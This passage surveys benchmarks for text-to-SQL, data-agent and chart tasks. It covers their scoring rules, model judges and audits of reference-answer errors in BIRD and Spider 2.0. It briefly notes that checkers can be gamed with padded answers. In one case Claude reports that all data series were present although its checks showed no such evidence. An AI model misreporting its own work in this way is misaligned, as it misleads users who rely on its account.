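Spider 2.0-Snow has the largest databases and also the highest score, partly because it is easier to check and to practise for than the original Spider 2.0 tasks. It has 547 questions, comes with prepared descriptions of the databases and requires no work on program files. According to XLANG Lab's website, *Spider 2.0*, the lab withdrew the original version in May 2025 and replaced it with a separate set of 68 project tasks. The lab had also published the reference answers to all the questions in December 2024 so that teams could score themselves. A team can therefore adjust its agent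 until the agent's answers match, whereas BIRD keeps its test databases hidden.

An answer can also match the reference and still be wrong. *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang) reports errors in more than half of the questions or reference queries sampled from both benchmarks. Unless the makers have since corrected these errors, a score of 96.7% partly reflects agreement with mistakes.

Scaffolds also make a large difference to scores. The Spider 2.0-Snow leaderboard has three entries that use Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. XLANG Lab's own simple agent scored 25.78% with it, an agent from Chat2DB scored 38.39%, and one from the delivery company Meituan scored 61.43%. A ranking of such entries is therefore weak evidence of which underlying model is better at SQL.

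### Conversations with a simulated user

In all these benchmarks, the model gets a single question and answers it. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests how models handle incomplete requests when the user can explain them. The researchers took tasks with clear instructions and removed information, such as the age at which a person counts as elderly or the definition of a term in the company's documents. The full benchmark has 600 tasks, each with about four such gaps. After the model solves the main request, the user asks a follow-up question, which may depend on a table that the model has just created.

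Having people answer every model's questions would cost too much, so a language model plays the user. Simulated users in earlier benchmarks sometimes revealed the answer. To prevent this, the simulator first sorts the model's question into one of three groups: questions about a planned gap, other reasonable questions, and improper ones, such as a request for the finished query. It then writes a reply that fits the group, using the relevant piece of the reference query if there is one. The model can ask only a limited number of questions, to represent the limits of a user's patience.

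Some tasks ask the model to change the data or the structure of the database, which earlier benchmarks left out. A command that deletes rows may not return a table, so the checker runs test cases written for the task instead of just comparing two results. These tasks add variety, but every gap in a request still has only one correct explanation, whereas a real user might not know what they mean by "elderly", or might change their mind after seeing the numbers.

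In 2025, GPT-5 completed 8.67% of the tasks in *BIRD-INTERACT* when the conversation was fixed, and 17.00% when it could decide when to explore the database or ask the user. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 74.3% on a different set of vague tasks, but the scores aren't comparable because that set left out SQL that was too hard for Claude. In *BIRD-INTERACT*, a model can also fail on the SQL, and if it fails the main request, it never gets to the follow-up.

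### Answers spread over several databases

The Data Agent Benchmark tests longer tasks, which can rarely be done with a single query. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, began by interviewing six enterprises building their own data agents. The interviews revealed four difficulties that other benchmarks mostly leave out. The data may be in several database systems, the same customer or product may have a different code in each, some facts appear only in free text, and some questions require specialist knowledge.

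The companies' data were private, so the researchers deliberately damaged public data instead. In a set of book reviews, they put the books in one database system and the reviews in another, then changed the codes that linked the two so that `bid_123` in one matched `bref_123` in the other. They also deleted the columns for publisher, language and publication date, and had a language model work those facts into sentences in another column. In a set of government contracts, one amount may appear as "1.5M" and another as "one million five hundred thousand dollars". The benchmark has 104 questions about 17 datasets in four database systems.

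The agent answers in its own words, and a script written for each question checks the reply for the correct answer. Numbers only need to fall within a set range, and names may have small spelling differences. This avoids failing an answer like "North, 120". But the script ignores anything else in the reply. An agent that answered "North or South" would pass the March question, and one asked for a list of books could pass by naming every book in the database. The researchers accepted this weakness because catching extra wrong information would have required human markers or a model judge. They also left out open questions, such as why sales are falling, which have no single answer.

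Each of three agents tried every question five times. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex was right in 57% of its attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simple scaffold in 52%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code in 48%. GPT-5.5 got 70% of the questions right at least once. These figures are averages that weight every dataset equally. No agent solved any of the three questions about patents, where dates appear in forms such as "March the 18th, 2019". The agents tried to extract the dates with search patterns, but no pattern covered all the forms. In a set of medical records, one agent's search for "male" also matched "female".

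The researchers used GPT-5 to classify the failures by cause. It attributed 57% of the wrong answers to faulty execution, 31% to a faulty plan and 11% to choosing the wrong data. A faulty plan would fail even if the agent carried it out perfectly. For example, an agent might plan to average the ratings of books when the question asks for the average over reviews. If one book has a single five-star review and another has 99 reviews averaging three stars, averaging the two books' ratings gives 4.0, but averaging all 100 reviews gives 3.02.

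The split between plans and execution is uncertain. GPT-5.4 classified 44% of the same failures as execution errors and 42% as planning errors, and a human reviewer fully agreed with GPT-5 on only 20 of 30 cases. In both models' classifications, agents rarely chose the wrong data. The descriptions of all the tables that the agents received probably don't explain this, because accuracy fell by at most 5 points when the researchers removed both the descriptions and the hints about the damaged data.

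### Decisions in a simulated company

Choosing the right data is harder in a larger warehouse. Argo-Bench, from the company TextQL, has 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows. The data describe a simulated food delivery business in New York with 81 million orders in 2024. TextQL matched the prices, pay and order volumes to public reports and added realistic kinds of fraud. It then exported the records in the format of Oracle E-Business Suite, which large companies use for their accounts.

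Because the company is simulated, the makers know things that a real company wouldn't, such as which couriers stole orders without being caught. The agent sees only the data warehouse. It can use SQL and Python, and it submits its answers through forms in a mock version of the company's internal software. In some of the 210 tasks, the agent files a figure or publishes the data behind a dashboard (a page of charts and key numbers for managers). In others, it forecasts next month's costs, divides up a budget or bans accounts.

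The forms identify the agent's final answer, so the checker doesn't have to search for the number in a longer reply. Decisions don't need a single correct answer. The checker scores a list of banned accounts by the fraud losses the bans prevent, minus the revenue lost from honest customers, so two different lists can both score well. However, the score then depends on the simulator's assumptions about how people behave rather than on a reference answer. If real couriers would respond to a pay cut differently than the simulator assumes, the checker rewards the wrong plan.

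Tomitsuka and colleagues tested 14 models available in September 2026. A task counts as solved if the agent scores at least 95 out of 100.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average score | Forecasts | Finance | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.8% | 59.5 | 35.3 | 90.0 | $4.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28.6% | 51.8 | 34.6 | 75.6 | $3.74 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.6% | 51.8 | 39.5 | 85.8 | $2.71 |
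| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.8% | 49.5 | 38.4 | 87.1 | $0.49 |

Claude Opus 5.5 leads by enough that the choice of tasks probably doesn't explain it, but the three models below it are too close to rank. Each model ran each task only once at each setting. Nine of the 14 models averaged below 35.

Many of the failed attempts used sound methods on the wrong records. In one task, the agent had to work out whether discounts paid off for members and for other customers. When a member's card is declined, the benefits continue for seven days and then stop, but the contract stays in the database for several more weeks. In 24 failed runs, the agent used the contract dates to decide who was a member, and seven of these runs had every other figure right to within a few dollars. As in the spreadsheet tasks, one wrong decision was enough to fail the whole job. In the only three runs that succeeded, the agent determined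 membership from the billing history and then checked it against orders where customers had received a benefit.

In other cases, the agent pursued the wrong goal. In one group of tasks, the agent must decide where to cut $9.6 million from the bonuses a company pays its couriers. GPT-6 Astra cut them where they brought in the fewest hours of work. But the company pays bonuses mainly to avoid the higher rates it has to offer when couriers are scarce, and in the simulation the plan lost $86,281. An equal cut everywhere would have saved about $400,000. Given the same instructions, Claude Opus 5.5 identified the purpose of the bonuses and saved $3.09 million, close to the maximum of $3.12 million. When the instructions included the purpose of the bonuses and the fact that the company had withheld some of them at random, the average score across all models and settings rose from 18.5 to 61.7. Much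 of the difficulty therefore came from information missing from the original instructions, although a good analyst might have asked for it.

Agents also measured the wrong thing. In one task, they had to count the location reports that the couriers' app sends. The app sends one every half hour from couriers who are waiting for work, but the warehouse keeps only one an hour. Of 47 completed runs, 46 got all 12 monthly totals wrong. GPT-6 Astra mentioned the gap in its answer but still submitted the incomplete count. The forms check only whether the data have the right structure, so they can't catch this sort of error. In the dashboard tasks, two thirds of the tables that passed this check scored zero for their contents.

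The forecasts were far too confident. Agents had to give a range with an 80% chance of containing the true value, but the range contained it in only 44.8% of 4,553 forecasts.

Models would probably make more mistakes on real data warehouses, because Argo-Bench has no outdated tables or contradictory figures. The consultants who helped design it called this the biggest difference from their customers' systems. Its creators left these problems out on purpose because, if two tables conflicted, the correct answer would depend on unwritten conventions.

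## Chart benchmarks scored by rules and by model judges

Comparing cells or query results can show whether a chart uses the right numbers, but not whether it is readable. A chart can also be as good as the reference while differing in type, colour and layout. Suppose the task is to chart March sales by region from the four-row table, and the reference is the Vega-Lite bar chart shown earlier. One model reproduces the reference but adds `"axis": null` to the horizontal channel, which removes the region names. Another swaps `x` and `y`, so the bars are horizontal and the names appear on the left.

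| Chart | Numbers behind it | Difference from the reference specification | Can a reader tell which region sold more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical bars with names | 120 and 90 | None | Yes |
| Vertical bars without names | 120 and 90 | One added setting | No |
| Horizontal bars with names | 120 and 90 | Both channels swapped | Yes |

A checker that compares only the numbers passes all three charts, including the unreadable one. Requiring the same specification as the reference would reject the horizontal bars, which are fine. Partial credit for similarity would score the unreadable chart above the horizontal bars, because it is closer to the reference.

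### Chart tasks made from SQL questions

Researchers usually built chart benchmarks by showing charts to experts and having them write matching requests, but there are too few experts to do this on a large scale. *nvBench* (2021) instead reuses text-to-SQL benchmarks such as Spider. A chart request must specify which data to fetch and how to draw it, and the database queries in these benchmarks already specify the data, so about half of the work is done.

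The method treats each SQL query as a tree, with branches for parts such as the columns, filter and grouping, and then edits the tree. For example, the earlier query for the region with the highest March sales returned "North, 120". Its last line, LIMIT 1, keeps only one row, so a chart of the result would have a single bar. Deleting that branch keeps both regions. Inserting a chart type then produces a bar chart or a pie chart, so one query can lead to several chart tasks. The question also has to be reworded, so "Which region sold most in March?" might become "Draw a bar chart of total March sales by region, highest first."

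Tasks made in this way name the quantity, the grouping and the filter, as SQL questions do, because the original question needed a single correct result. *nvBench 2.0* (2025) points out that the original nvBench and a conversational version, Dial-NVBench, therefore assume one correct chart for every request. If a reference query contains the wrong filter, the reference chart has it too. The tables are also tidy and the questions overlap with those of the SQL benchmark, as with NL2Formula's spreadsheet tasks, so good scores on both Spider and nvBench are weak evidence of a wider skill.

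### Layers of checks and sets of valid charts

Matching the specification is the simplest way to score such tasks, and the three charts above show its weakness. Some later benchmarks divide the scoring into layers. *DV-World* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists two of these in its survey of the field: VisEval (2024), with 2,524 tasks, and Text2Vis (2025), with 1,985. A layered check can first test whether the code runs and draws anything, then whether the chart contains the right data, and finally whether a person could read it. The chart with unnamed bars would pass the first two layers and fail the last. Layered results are more informative than a single pass or fail because a crash and a missing label require different fixes.

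Readability is the hardest aspect of a chart to score with rules. A program can detect a missing axis, but overlapping labels, colours that are too similar and a legend that hides part of a line each need a separate rule. Text2Vis uses a model judge to score readability.

*nvBench 2.0* has 7,878 tasks with deliberately ambiguous requests, each with several valid charts. For example, "Show sales by region" could mean total sales or average monthly sales, and bars or a pie could show either. With a list of valid charts, a checker can accept any of them and still reject a chart of sales by month.

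The list has to be complete, though, and it grows quickly. Two readings of "sales", three suitable chart types and two sort orders make 12 charts. If the list leaves out a good design, the checker marks that design as an error, just as it would with a single reference.

### Scoring only the numbers behind a dashboard

Another solution is to score the data behind a chart and ignore the drawing. Hu, Tok and colleagues (2026) do this for dashboards in *BI-AGENT and BI-BENCH*. They collected more than 3,000 public project files from Power BI, Microsoft's dashboard software, and chose 100 charts whose purpose was clear. They used each chart's title, such as "Sales amount, budget and forecast comparison by month and year", as the question, and the table that Power BI exports from behind the chart as the reference answer. The model has to produce only that table, because there is no single correct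 way to draw the chart.

BI-Bench therefore tests the work that comes before a chart. The average project has 10.6 tables, many of them exported from spreadsheets. One sales table has a row for each shop and a column for each month, which is convenient for a person reading it. The budget table lists months in rows, so the model has to turn the sales table's month columns into rows before it can join the two.

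Some questions have more than one reference table. For a question about the difference between income and expenses in each department, the checker accepts a table with just the difference or one that also includes income and expenses. Two experts agreed on these alternatives without seeing any model's output. The checker can therefore accept answers with useful extra columns, which ordinary execution accuracy marks wrong.

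The checker is less strict with small numbers. It treats two values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.5 plus 1% of the value. For sales in the thousands, this allows only for rounding. But if a table stores profit margins as fractions, the checker would accept 0.10 when the right answer is 0.55.

Hu, Tok and colleagues ran every model ten times, with SQL and with Python. They then repeated the tests with three extra tools, for finding relevant tables, reshaping them and predicting joins. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the models:

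| Model | SQL | SQL with tools | Python | Python with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 48.2 | 61.9 | 57.4 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.7 | 60.2 | 59.5 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.1 | 55.2 | 48.6 | 60.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20.0 | 36.7 | 55.6 | 62.7 |

The two best models are too close to rank on 100 questions. Still, o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, keeps up with the much newer GPT-5.5. Preparing the data was a large part of the difficulty, since tools that only prepare data raised scores by 9 to 17 points in SQL.

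Systems built for text-to-SQL did poorly. Four open models that score above 70% on BIRD got between 6.0% and 17.3% in SQL on this benchmark. An agent that scores above 70% on a version of Spider 2.0 got 26.3%, while GPT-5.5, the model it runs on, got 46.7% in the plain scaffold. High scores on clean databases were therefore a poor guide to how well these systems would handle the data behind a dashboard.

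### Native charts, repairs and dashboards

DV-World scores the numbers and the drawing together. Its 260 tasks come from Excel forums and Kaggle, a site where people share datasets. The 18 specialists who built the benchmark altered the values and replaced identifying names. Half of the tasks use spreadsheets: 50 ask for a new native chart, 50 for a repair and 30 for a dashboard. Another 80 ask the agent to adapt an existing chart in code, and the last 50 are vague requests that it must clarify.

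A new chart has to pass three tests before the main scoring. The workbook must contain a chart, the chart must not cover the data, and its values must come from cells. The last test catches a fault that doesn't show in an image of the chart. If an agent types 120 and 90 directly into the chart, the bars look right but won't change when someone corrects the figures in the cells.

The score is then an average of two parts:

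```
S = w × S_rubric + (1 − w) × S_table,  with w = 0.5
```

S_rubric is the share of rubric points that a model judge awards. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives both the chart and its numbers. S_table is the share of cells in the agent's data table that match the reference table.

One task asks for a bubble chart of medical expenses by age and smoking. The chart should have eight bubbles, one for smokers and one for non-smokers in each of four age groups, and their size should show the number of people. The rubric has 20 one-point items. Nine concern the data, such as whether smokers aged 50 to 64 have average expenses of $38,748.35. Six cover the type of chart and how it uses the data, and five cover presentation, including titles and currency signs.

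Suppose an agent plots median expenses instead of averages and gets everything else right. It fails six of the 20 items, which gives it 70%: one on bubble height, four on particular bubbles, and one on the use of averages. If its table has five columns and eight rows, only the eight expense figures are wrong, so 80% of the cells match. The final score is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 80 = 75, even though every bubble is at the wrong height.

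The table match also misses some errors, which the rubric has to catch. The checker compares each column separately, as an unordered collection of values, so that row order doesn't matter. A table that swaps the two regions' sales, giving North 90 and South 120, would get full marks because each column still contains the right values. The checker also divides by the number of cells in the agent's table, so a table that leaves out South could score 100%.

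Meng and colleagues score chart repairs using only rules. They start with a working chart and damage it, for instance by setting axis limits that hide the data. The agent gets the file with a complaint such as "Why is my line chart flat?" The checker identifies the properties that the damage changed, and each must match the original chart almost exactly. This check is repeatable, takes little computation, and doesn't penalise a change of colour elsewhere. But if the original axis limits were automatic, an agent that types in sensible limits may fail even though the chart is readable again.

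The model judge does all the scoring for dashboards. The rubric for a dashboard on New York house prices has 28 items. Some are about content, such as covering all five boroughs and leaving out sales of $1,000 or less, and others are about layout, such as aligning the charts in a grid.

| Model | New charts | Repairs | Dashboards | All spreadsheet tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.07 | 48.00 | 35.29 | 40.48 |
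| GPT-5.2 | 34.43 | 42.00 | 33.98 | 37.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28.31 | 36.00 | 36.35 | 33.12 |
| GLM-4.7 | 19.16 | 40.00 | 38.03 | 31.53 |
| People | 80.81 | 88.00 | 87.34 | – |

The best overall score, 40.48, combines the 48% of repairs that Gemini 3 Pro completed with average points on the other tasks, where even a poor chart can earn some points. So, like MBABench's rubric points, the score doesn't show how many charts were good enough to use.

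Weighting the two scores equally also affects some rankings. For new charts, GLM-4.7 matched 32.34% of table cells but earned only about 6% of the rubric points. If the rubric counted for 40% of the total instead of half, GLM-4.7 would move ahead of Grok-4, and at 60% it would fall behind a model it now beats. The top models would stay in the same order.

The comparison with people is rough. Ten people completed 50 tasks in total, drawn from all parts of the benchmark, and could use search engines and AI assistants. Other participants marked their work, while a model judge or a rule marked the agents' work. Still, these differences can't easily explain a gap of 40 to 50 points. All the models date from 2025, so the gap may be smaller now.

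In the adaptation tasks, the agent receives a picture of an existing chart, new data and a list of changes. The judge compares the agent's chart with a reference image on 16 points, including colours, fonts and spacing. Requiring one design is fair here because the user has asked to keep the style. The best score was 51.44, and results varied with the charting library.

### Vague requests for charts

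The dialogue tasks resemble those in BIRD-INTERACT. In one, the user asks for a chart of airports at high elevation without specifying that this means the highest tenth of all airports in the data. Tasks have about three such gaps on average. GPT-5 mini plays the user from a written description of the user's goal, and refuses requests for code or column names. Meng and colleagues checked 150 of these conversations by hand and found that the simulated user was faithful to the description in 88.67% of them.

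The final score multiplies the judge's rubric score by a factor for the conversation:

```
factor = 0.5 + 0.5 × (answered − refused) / (asked + 1)
```

An agent that asks no questions has a factor of 0.5, so it loses half of its rubric score. One answered question raises the factor to 0.75, and three raise it to 0.875. Every answered question raises the factor, whether or not the agent needed the answer, although Meng and colleagues intend the factor to discourage redundant questions.

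This decides the ranking:

| Model | Rubric score | Conversation factor | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 51.10 | 79.57% | 40.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.30 | 74.05% | 37.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.58 | 69.25% | 35.09 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.08 | 66.83% | 34.43 |

The four models have nearly the same rubric scores, so they are effectively tied on the quality of the finished chart. Grok-4 leads only because of how it asked questions. Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 asked questions frequently, but this did not always lead to better charts, while Gemini 3 Pro gained the most from asking. People scored 79.60.

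In 60% of its failures, GPT-5.2 had learned what the user wanted but didn't manage to produce it. GLM-4.7 more often failed to ask, and drew a simpler chart than the user had requested.

### How closely the judge agrees with experts

Much of DV-World depends on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so Meng and colleagues compared its marks with those of human experts on 210 tasks, with more than 3,000 rubric items. They report the result as a weighted kappa. Kappa measures how far two markers agree beyond what chance alone would produce:

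```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Suppose two markers each pass 80% of the items. If they marked at random, they would agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. A judge that passed every item would have a kappa of zero, even though it would agree with either marker 80% of the time. Weighted kappa also treats a one-point difference as less serious than a difference of several points.

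Kappa was 0.821 between the judge and the experts, and 0.903 between the experts. The judge is therefore somewhat less reliable than a second expert, but far better than chance. The high agreement between experts suggests that the rubrics are clear. It doesn't show that they are complete, because everyone marked the same items. If the rubric has no item on whether the vertical axis starts at zero, a chart with a misleading axis loses no marks for it, however well the markers agree.

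Five judges also scored the same five agents. Four ranked the agents in the same order as the human markers did. The fifth, GPT-4o, swapped Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, which the main judge had scored only 0.3 points apart. Most of the agents' scores were far apart, which made the agents easy to rank.

A judge may also favour models from its own company, but there is little sign of it here. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 4.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, and by 3.4 and 3.7 points with the two OpenAI judges, so the choice of judge changed the lead by at most 1.2 points.

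### Three judges and a majority vote

The 24 chart tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* use stricter rubrics, in which the judge marks every item as a pass or a fail. One task asks for a "football field" chart, which uses horizontal bars to show the range of values that each of six methods gives for a company. The rubric for this task has 24 items, half on format and half on data. Six of the items are about whether bars are light or dark blue. A chart with perfect formatting and six wrong ranges could therefore get half the points.

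In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of eight models on charts, at 62.5%, with GLM-4.6V as the judge. It is unclear what this figure measures. The paper describes it as an average share of rubric items, but all eight models' scores are exact multiples of 1/24, as if whole charts had passed or failed. A separate breakdown in the same paper gives Claude 76.2. Claude's average share of rubric items was 71.09% with GPT-5.5 as the judge and 62.35% with Qwen3.7-plus. The judges ranked the eight models in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.924, so the scores are better evidence of Claude's lead over the other models than of how correct its charts are.

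The researchers then combined the three judges' decisions, passing an item if at least two judges had passed it. To test this method, people with finance experience checked all 806 rubric decisions on Claude's charts.

| Judge | Agreement with the human audit |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 90.9% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% |
| Majority of the three | 94.5% |

Voting helped, but less than it would if the judges made unrelated mistakes. With these error rates, two or more independent judges would be wrong on the same item about 1.9% of the time, or on 15 of the 806 items. The majority disagreed with the audit on 5.5%, or about 44. Some of those items may be ambiguous, or the human marker may have been wrong. If neither explains the difference, the judges tend to make the same mistakes, and adding more judges of the same kind would not fix that.

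These percentages can't be compared directly with DV-World's kappa of 0.821, because kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. If both the judges and the people passed about 70% of the items, 90.9% agreement would be a kappa of about 0.78 and 94.5% would be about 0.87. The audit also covered only the best model. Weaker models may make different mistakes, and nobody has checked whether the judges detect those as reliably.

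Despite these faults, model judges can assess things that the available rules can't. In one task, Claude had to compare sales of two product types over two years, with the types stacked in each column and the columns grouped by year. Its Python library couldn't make such a chart, so Claude laid one chart over another. The columns overlapped and hid part of the data. Claude's checks of the file found no evidence that the chart was right, but Claude said that all four data series were present. The judge passed 3 of 23 items.

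A judge can also score only what the benchmark's software can extract. Another task required a sunburst chart, which shows a hierarchy as rings. Claude considered imitating it with nested doughnut charts, which its library supports, but instead built a real one by writing the chart's code directly into the Excel file. The software found no chart to export, so the task failed completely. The imitation might have earned partial credit, although it wasn't what the user had asked for.

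The judges' marks are most useful for showing what kind of mistake models make. In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, every model did better on format than on data. Claude scored 82.0 on format and 72.7 on data, and the weakest model, MiniMax M2.5, scored 64.7 and 31.4. In DV-World, wrong data caused more than half of the errors in new charts and 69% of those in repairs. Models find it easier to follow a formatting instruction, such as making the bars blue, than to work out which rows the bars should include. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in getting the right data, which SQL queries and spreadsheet formulas also require.

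## Audits of how far the automatic scores can be trusted

All these scores depend on something a person prepared in advance, such as a reference query, a finished workbook or a rubric. If it contains a mistake, a model can lose a point for a right answer, or gain one by making the same mistake. Several teams have checked for such mistakes, most of them in text-to-SQL, where anyone with the database can run the reference query and see whether it answers the question.

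### An AI reviewer and a panel of experts

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined the 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, which BIRD's makers selected from its development set, and the 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow that have public reference queries.

An AI agent first reviewed each question, along with any hint, the reference query and a description of the tables. It ran its own queries to test parts of the reference query, taking up to 30 steps, and wrote a report. Two of the four researchers separately checked every question the agent flagged, and all four discussed any disagreements. They then looked for similar mistakes in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also added errors found in an earlier audit by the company Arcwise.

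In BIRD Mini-Dev, the agent flagged 274 questions, and the experts confirmed errors in 228 of them. The agent missed 23 of the 161 errors on Arcwise's list. Adding these and the errors found in the search for similar mistakes brought the total to 263 questions, or 52.8%. In Spider 2.0-Snow, the agent flagged 79 questions, the experts confirmed errors in 70, and the total was 76, or 62.8%. Kang and the same co-authors reported 66.1% for Spider 2.0-Snow in an earlier conference version of the audit. The 62.8% figure is better because the earlier version used the questions as they stood before July 2025, when the benchmark's makers reworded some for clarity.

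Jin and colleagues sorted the errors into four kinds. The percentages are shares of the faulty questions and add up to more than 100% because one question can have several errors.

| Kind of error | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't do what the question asks | A weather query gives latitude before longitude to a function that expects the reverse | 29.3% | 48.7% |
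| The query misreads the data or the schema | A query about schools leaves out the condition that separates schools from school districts | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| The query or hint gets a fact about the subject wrong | A hint equates grades 1 to 12 with "K-12", which also includes kindergarten | 10.6% | 11.8% |
| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables | 29.7% | 23.7% |

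Such an error is easy to miss. The weather question is about a point in the Persian Gulf, but its reference query searches around a point in northern Ukraine and still runs without an error message.

An error rate of 52.8% doesn't mean that 52.8% of the marks are wrong. For example, some of BIRD's hints say to calculate a patient's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. Jin and colleagues count this as an error because the result is a year too high for anyone whose birthday is still to come that year. But a model that follows the hint gets the same number as the reference query and passes. The effect on scores therefore needs a separate test.

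### What the corrections did to scores and ranks

For that test, Jin and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's full development set of 1,534. They found and corrected errors in 48. Of these, 41 needed a different reference query, 19 a different question and 17 a different hint. In six cases they also changed the data.

One of the 48 asks which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The database contains several races of that name, and it is unclear whether the answer should be the driver's name or ID number. The reference query also sorted the lap times as text, which ranks 2:05 as slower than 11:00 because the character 2 comes after 1. No lap in the original data exposed the mistake, so Jin and colleagues added an invented driver with a third lap of just over 11 minutes. They also reworded the question to cover every year and ask for the ID, which lengthened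 it from 19 words to 38.

They then ran 16 open-source agents from the BIRD leaderboard on both versions of the 100 questions. Relative changes in score ranged from −7% to +31%, and 12 of the 16 agents improved. CHESS gained the most, rising from 62 correct answers to 81 and from seventh place to a tie for first. Contextual-SQL, the previous leader, fell to seventh. One agent rose nine places, from 14th to fifth, and two others fell nine.

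For the average agent, the marks on 16.4 of every 100 answers changed from wrong to right, and 8.0 changed from right to wrong. About 24 marks per 100 therefore changed, although the net gain was only 8.4 points.

Many of the changes came from the keyword DISTINCT, which tells a query to count each item only once. Without it, a query that counts how many patients had a blood test may count someone who was tested three times as three patients. CHESS gained 12 points on questions where only the reference query had changed, and in five of these questions the original reference lacked DISTINCT. According to Kang, another agent, OpenSearch-SQL, had left out DISTINCT in four questions where the human annotators had also left it out. It had received points for making the same mistake as the annotators and lost them after the correction.

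The agents' ranking on the 100 original questions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with their ranking on the full development set, but only 0.32 with their ranking on the corrected versions of those questions. The 0.32 is a rough estimate, because with 16 agents the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.7. Some of the change in ranking also comes from the new wording of questions and hints. When people corrected only the reference queries, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the fully corrected one.

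The agents are also old, and several ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the new ranking is of little use for choosing an agent today. The result is better evidence about the benchmark, because at least six agents matched or beat the original top agent once the questions were corrected.

### Why estimates for BIRD run from 17% to 53%

Hu and colleagues, who compared SQL with pandas, corrected 259 of the same 1,534 development questions, or about 17%, which is a third of the rate for BIRD Mini-Dev. Two other teams found rates between these two. For *MCI-SQL* (2026), which presents a text-to-SQL system, ten graduate students spent 15 days checking the whole development set. For *SALUS* (2026), by Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, two PhD students checked 200 random questions, and two professors settled disagreements.

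| Audit | Questions covered | Share with an error | How the team decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 1,534 | 16.9% | Three models, then experts for 341 questions |
| *MCI-SQL* | 1,534 | 26.9% | Ten graduate students |
| Zhou and colleagues | 200 at random | 34.0% | Two PhD students and two professors |
| Jin and colleagues | 100 at random | 48.0% | AI reviewer and SQL experts |
| Jin and colleagues | 498 (Mini-Dev) | 52.8% | AI reviewer and SQL experts |

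The low figure probably has much to do with how Hu and colleagues chose the questions for expert review. Three language models first checked the reference queries. The models agreed on 1,193 questions, and Hu and colleagues accepted those queries without showing them to an expert. Experts saw only the other 341 and corrected 259, about three quarters.

This procedure misses mistakes that the models share with the annotators, which can easily happen. The condition that separates schools from districts uses a column that is described in BIRD as not useful, so a model that follows the description will leave it out too. A model that follows the hint about "K-12" will likewise agree with the faulty query. Two of the three models also came from Alibaba's Qwen family, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

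A comparison with Zhou and colleagues' test also suggests that the screening was lenient. They had four models from three companies write their own queries for almost the same questions, and the majority got a different result from the reference on 46.9% of them. Hu and colleagues sent only 22% to their experts. Some of the disagreements with the reference were the models' mistakes, but about 70% of those checked by hand pointed to an error in the benchmark.

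The teams also had different standards. For *MCI-SQL*, the students kept a faulty query if the corrected one returned the same result on the existing data. For example, they would have kept a query that sorts lap times as text if it happened to return the right result. Jin and colleagues counted such queries as errors. They also counted ambiguous questions, but this can explain only part of the gap, because 41 of their 48 faulty questions needed a new query. Some of these queries, however, may have changed only to fit a reworded question.

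Even experts who apply the same standard sometimes disagree, so no single percentage is the true error rate. The two PhD students who reviewed 298 questions for Zhou and colleagues gave the same verdict on 86% of them before discussing them. Somewhere between a quarter and a half of the questions have a fault that careful reviewers would object to, and the estimate of 17% is probably too low.

BIRD's makers have tried to fix the problem. They cleaned the development set in September 2023, which raised GPT-4's score from 46.35% to 49.15%. In November 2025 they released another revision, for which five PhD researchers led a review of every question (BIRD-SQL, 2025). However, 47 of the 68 faulty questions that Zhou and colleagues had found in their random sample were unchanged.

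To estimate the error rate in the whole revised set, Zhou and colleagues used SALUS, a program that combines the four models' results with simple rules, such as whether a question with "how many" has a query that counts something. SALUS flagged 37.2% of the questions. A raw count like this includes false alarms and leaves out missed errors, so they measured both on 200 questions that they had checked by hand:

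```
true rate = (flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)
          = (0.372 − 0.09) / (0.86 − 0.09)
          = 0.37
```

The uncertainty range is 30% to 43%. The same method gave 39% for an earlier version of BIRD, so the revision seems to have made little difference, even though Zhou and colleagues confirmed that at least 109 of the replaced queries, 7% of the set, had been wrong. Either some replacements are also wrong, or the estimates are too rough to show the improvement. The estimate for the original Spider benchmark was 27%.

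Zhou and colleagues also calculated that a lead on the BIRD development set has to be about 5 points before it can be trusted. The top agent leads each of the next 20 by less than that. The 5-point figure is a worst case because it assumes that every correction helps one agent and hurts the other, while in practice many corrections would affect both in the same way. Smaller leads may therefore be real, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which ones are.

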